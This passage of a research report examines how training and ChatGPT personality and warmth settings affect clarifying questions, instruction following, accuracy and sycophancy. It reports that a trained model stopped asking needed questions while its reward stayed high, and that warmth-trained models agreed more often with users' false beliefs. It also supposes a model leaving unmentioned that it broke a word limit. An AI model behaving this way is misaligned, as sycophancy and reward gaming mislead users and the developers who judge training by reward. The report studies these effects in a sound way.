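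Training can also make models ask too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to ask questions until they could tell which object a user meant. In one run, after about 8,000 practice conversations, the model stopped asking a second question. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of cases that required two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, so a developer who watched only the reward could easily have missed the problem.

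### Gains with real users

Most of these results depend on simulated users, which are easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made agents look more successful than they were with people.

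Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this matters for training. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the copy trained with an ordinary model role-playing the user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real people's messages to ChatGPT, the figure was 58.1%. Training rewarded the general quality of responses, so the study provides little evidence about clarifying questions in particular.

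CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing user, but its gains did carry over to people. It saved them time and raised their satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the untrained model, although some complained that it asked for information they had already given. Its larger base model or its reward for engagement might explain the different outcome.

Making the simulated user less helpful during training doesn't seem to be enough. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who left out information. On one benchmark, these agents' scores dropped less when they were tested with such users, but only because their scores with helpful users were lower to begin with.

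In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of clarifying questions with real people. They trained Qwen3 8B to ask about details missing from a request for an image, and rewarded it for the share of those details it recovered. With simulated users and the same number of questions, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the models couldn't ask, so the gain came from the questions rather than better guesses.

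In the study with people, 76 participants tried to reproduce a picture by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. The trained model's final descriptions and images were closer to the original than the untrained model's, and participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but a round took 440 seconds instead of 534. Similarity improved less than with simulated users, though people also wrote their own opening requests, which were often detailed.

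Both models asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped them, so the study tested what they asked but not whether they could stop at the right time. In simulations where the trained models could stop on their own, they stopped too early, and the share of missing details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help, since the resulting model recovered slightly less with such users than the model trained with patient ones.

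## Do personality and tone settings change how a model follows instructions or asks questions?

Any ChatGPT user can make the model sound friendlier or more formal from a settings menu. OpenAI describes these settings as changes in how the model communicates, but by its own descriptions, some also affect when the model asks questions. Experiments on warmth have also found effects on accuracy.

### The controls and what overrides them

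ChatGPT has seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says that choosing one doesn't change what ChatGPT can do, but it tells users to expect "an occasional clarifying question or two" from Friendly and an immediate direct answer from Efficient. These descriptions cover how the model handles an unclear request as well as how it sounds.

OpenAI's sample replies show less of a difference. When a user asks how to spend a rainy day indoors, the Efficient setting lists activities. The Friendly setting suggests some things for comfort and others for getting unstuck, which covers two readings of the request without asking which one the user meant. None of the nine Friendly sample replies contains a question, although some are only opening lines.

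In December 2025, ChatGPT gained separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set each to More, Default or Less. OpenAI promises in *Characteristics in ChatGPT* that a less warm response will be just as long and complete. But in its example responses giving job interview tips, only the less warm one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics.

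Users can also write custom instructions. OpenAI suggests using them to state a preferred tone and to tell ChatGPT to ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, who leads OpenAI's applications business, acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes kept using em dashes after a user had told it not to, and that a user-defined personality could drift during a conversation. Simo expected GPT-5.1 to follow such instructions more reliably over several turns. Anthropic has offered similar controls for Claude, called styles and preferences.

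OpenAI's help pages don't explain how presets and traits reach the model. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the system prompt for a retired preset called Nerdy, and the other presets probably work similarly. Developers who use the API write a personality into the system or developer prompt. They can also change a separate verbosity setting, which the application sends with the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* lists medium as the default and recommends low for shorter responses.

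A user's request generally overrides a preset. If someone who has chosen Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to write functional code without the chatty style. The same applies to emails and résumés. Instructions during a conversation can change or hide a preset's style, and a saved memory that conflicts with the preset may override it. The chain of command ranks system text above the user's messages, so OpenAI must intend presets as defaults that a user can change.

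In the case of the two reports, a preset should therefore affect the model's remarks to the user but not the summary, which is a document for the board. A preset could affect whether the model mentions which report it chose, because that is part of its remarks.

### What OpenAI combined in GPT-5.1

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the new Instant model as both warmer by default and better at following instructions, and introduces the Professional, Candid and Quirky presets.

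The evidence that GPT-5.1 follows instructions better than GPT-5 is a single conversation. A user tells the model to always respond with six words, then asks where to travel in the summer. GPT-5 answers in six words but then adds more suggestions and offers to name specific cities. GPT-5.1 uses exactly six words every time. The example also shows how a strict limit can remove questions, because GPT-5.1 did not offer more detail.

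In another example, a user feels stressed. GPT-5 lists relaxation techniques, then offers to tailor them if the user explains what kind of stress it is. GPT-5.1 opens more warmly, sorts its techniques by how the user might be feeling, and offers a five-minute routine. The tone and the handling of the missing detail changed together, and OpenAI didn't test them separately. GPT-5.1 Instant could also now reason before answering harder questions, so the launch is no evidence that a warmer tone helps or harms instruction following.

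### Rules about asking inside a "personality"

In its GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI distinguishes personality, meaning how the assistant sounds, from collaboration style, which includes when it asks questions.

The distinction is useful, but the guide's examples don't follow it. Both of its sample texts are headed "Personality", and both contain rules about asking questions. Its suggested outline for a complete prompt also puts collaboration style under that heading, then mentions asking again under "Stop rules". An older guide, OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, has more examples like these.

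| Sample personality | What it tells the model to do when something is unclear |
|---|---|
| Steady (GPT-5.5 guide) | Make reasonable assumptions, and ask only if the missing detail would materially change the answer or create real risk |
| Expressive (GPT-5.5 guide) | Ask good questions while the problem is blurry, then be decisive |
| Fact-Based (older guide) | Point out the ambiguity, then state assumptions or ask concise questions |
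| Exploratory (older guide) | Explain an ambiguous concept in steps and suggest further resources |
| Efficient (older guide) | No rule about ambiguity, but a ban on greetings, opinions and closing remarks |

If a developer replaces the steady text with the expressive one because customers find the assistant dull, the assistant should become livelier, but it may also ask more questions. The steady assistant would probably write the Valentine's card when asked, while the expressive one might first ask about the husband. If customers then complained about the questions, the developer might wrongly blame the livelier tone.

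The efficient text could have the opposite effect. A model might apply its ban on closing remarks to a last line such as "I used the auditor's report", and so guess without telling the user. The older guide advises developers to use personalities to set how an agent responds, "not what it must do", but a rule against guessing is surely about what it must do.

OpenAI separates tone from asking questions more clearly in its guide to GPT-6, with prompts about asking under "Initiative and follow-through" and prompts about tone and formatting under "Personality and writing style". Even so, in one of the style prompts, OpenAI tells the model not to add statements about what it won't do. OpenAI wants to remove padding, but a model that applied the rule broadly might not tell the user that it had ignored a word limit.

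Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the rules about asking questions in a separate block and leaving that block unchanged when they adjust the tone. ChatGPT users can't edit a preset, but they can add a rule about asking questions to their custom instructions.

### Training models to be warm

A text that mentions only tone could also change other aspects of a model's behavior. The best-known evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations.

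An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had to preserve every factual detail and keep additions short, while offering reassurance, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. "Warmth" in this experiment therefore includes validation as well as a friendly tone, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate claims.

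Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also added remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a false belief ("I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France). The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| What the user's message contains | Additional errors, in percentage points |
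|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the test, so seven points is a large change. The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the originals did.

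Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most important check was to train three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on this data didn't by itself cause the decline. But the cold responses were also direct and concise, which may have helped.

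### A challenge from neutral training

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a comparison with training that leaves the tone unchanged is missing. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three newer or similar small models on either the original responses or warm rewrites. The table shows the models' average accuracy on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, covering misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

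| Model | Before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Neutral training harmed the model about as much as warm training did. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests. That is plausible, but the original responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, and imitating them could also make a newer model worse.

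The study is good evidence that, in models of this size, a drop in accuracy after warm training needn't come from the warmth. It doesn't show whether the same is true of larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and training those models on the same conversations without the warmth did little harm. Fine-tuning of any kind may do more harm to small models.

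The study also doesn't overturn the finding on sycophancy. In its own sycophancy test, the three models gave a non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

Another of its results suggests that uniform warmth does matter. Besides the warm version, Shi and colleagues trained a version of each model on responses whose tone varied with the task. In a second experiment, for example, they used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for correcting false beliefs and a warm one for emotional support. The MASK test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. It has only 125 questions, but the uniformly warm version scored lower in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points.

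### A trained style can spread

Training for one preset can affect people who never chose it, as OpenAI found with its Nerdy preset. Nerdy had its own system prompt, with instructions to use playful language, and its own reward during reinforcement learning. That reward turned out to favour responses that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up roughly 80 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. But as mentions became more common with the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it, yet mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, because GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

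An unwanted mention of a goblin is harmless, but if OpenAI rewarded the Friendly style for asking questions, or the Efficient style for answering immediately, that habit might spread in the same way. OpenAI hasn't reported that this happened. Still, the goblin episode means that comparing two ChatGPT presets can underestimate the effects of training for them, since the training may affect both.

### Warmth added by a prompt

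Setting ChatGPT's warmth to More doesn't retrain the model, so experiments with prompts resemble it more closely than experiments with training. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, the effects were smaller and less consistent than after training. Still, when the questions included false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and 12 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

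Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on two models from 2024. GPT-4o mini solved 91.5% of maths problems with the least warm prompt, and its score fell steadily to 84.6% as they added warmth. With the warmth instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional avoided nearly all of this loss. Some of the lost marks may reflect formatting, because the researchers accepted only exact matches on both tests.

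Llama 3.1 8B reacted very differently to the same warmth instructions. Its maths score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, but its accuracy on medical reasoning halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues think the longer prompt may have helped the model work through the maths step by step. Researchers who compare a long, warm prompt with a short, neutral one can therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of tone.

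Newer models still respond strongly to such prompts. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user pushed for an unjustified answer over five messages. In one illustration, a team leader is sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. A good response acknowledges the leader's frustration but points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

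The researchers counted failures of sycophancy, such as unearned praise and giving in to pressure, and failures of coldness, such as ignoring or misrepresenting what the user had shared. They compared an ordinary system prompt with one that required accuracy in a neutral tone. For four models, they also tried a third prompt that kept the main accuracy rules but called for proportionate warmth.

| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy, neutral tone | Accuracy, warm tone |
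|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coldness | 0.9% | 15.5% | Under 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coldness | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |

Adding warmth to the accuracy rules made all four models more sycophantic, by 5 to 18 points. This agrees with what Ibrahim and colleagues found in much older models. But the prompt with both still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more compared with the ordinary prompt, so a warm tone doesn't prevent a model from correcting people if the prompt also tells it to.

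The accuracy prompt also changed the tone more than its purpose required. It made all eight models colder, with Claude Fable 5.1 going from 1.8% to 12.8%. On a smaller set of conversations, a three-sentence request for accuracy also made three of four models colder. Pulipaka and colleagues hand-tuned the warm prompt to their own scoring rules, so its results are probably optimistic. A single judge model also did all the scoring.

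Neither study tested ChatGPT's own warmth setting. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ordinary chats have run on GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna since October 2026, and the experiments didn't include either model.

### Tone and checkable constraints

These experiments measured accuracy, honesty and agreement, not whether a model kept to a word limit or a required format. If the model followed OpenAI's rule that a preset shouldn't change the style of a requested document, the preset wouldn't interfere with many such constraints. But if a word limit applied to the whole response, a friendly opening such as "Happy to help with this!" could still push the response over it.

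Personality text also adds instructions to the prompt, and models are less likely to meet all the requirements as their number grows. The sample text for the Efficient preset contains about ten rules. Most are easy to follow, and some, like the ban on greetings, would help with a word limit. A preset could raise compliance with one constraint and lower it with another, so an average over many constraints might hide both effects.

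A fair test would give a model the IFBench prompts under several personality texts of equal length and report the results separately for each type of constraint. It should also record whether the failures came from the requested content or from the remarks around it, since only the remarks would be easy for a user to delete.

### How to test the effect on questions

None of these experiments counted clarifying questions. A warmer model might ask more of them, because showing interest in someone often involves asking about their situation, or fewer, because a model inclined to please might avoid delaying the answer. The results on sycophancy don't favour either guess.

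Rules about asking questions have more predictable effects than tone does. On VagueBench, a prompt that encouraged questions made Qwen3.5 27B ask far more often, whether requests were vague or complete. A similar rule would probably have much the same effect under the heading "Personality", so any test of tone has to keep such rules constant.

The experiment could combine two tones, warm and neutral, with three rules about asking questions: no rule, the steady text's preference for assumptions, and the expressive text's invitation to ask. Each model would answer the same clear and unclear requests under all six prompts, which should be equally long. Comparing warm with neutral under the same rule would isolate the effect of tone, and comparing the rules under the same tone would show how much of a personality's effect comes from its collaboration style.

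A friendly model often ends with an offer, such as GPT-5.1's five-minute routine, which the judge should not count as a clarifying question even if it ends in a question mark. The judge should also record stated assumptions, because a neutral model that asks fewer questions but states more of its assumptions may serve the user just as well.

A test also needs enough requests to detect a change in how often a model asks clarifying questions. With 250 unclear requests per prompt, as in VagueBench, a rise from 10% to 20% would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but a rise from 2% to 4% would not. Many chat models ask at about these lower rates when nothing in the prompt encourages them to ask.

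Measuring the effect of training would take a second experiment. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same conversations, one on a warm version and the other on a neutral version with the same clarifying questions, and then test both with an identical prompt. If the warm copy asked questions more or less often than the neutral one, the difference would come from the training. OpenAI could run a simpler version of the first experiment by randomly assigning volunteers to Friendly or Efficient, though that would measure the effect of each preset as a whole rather than its tone alone.
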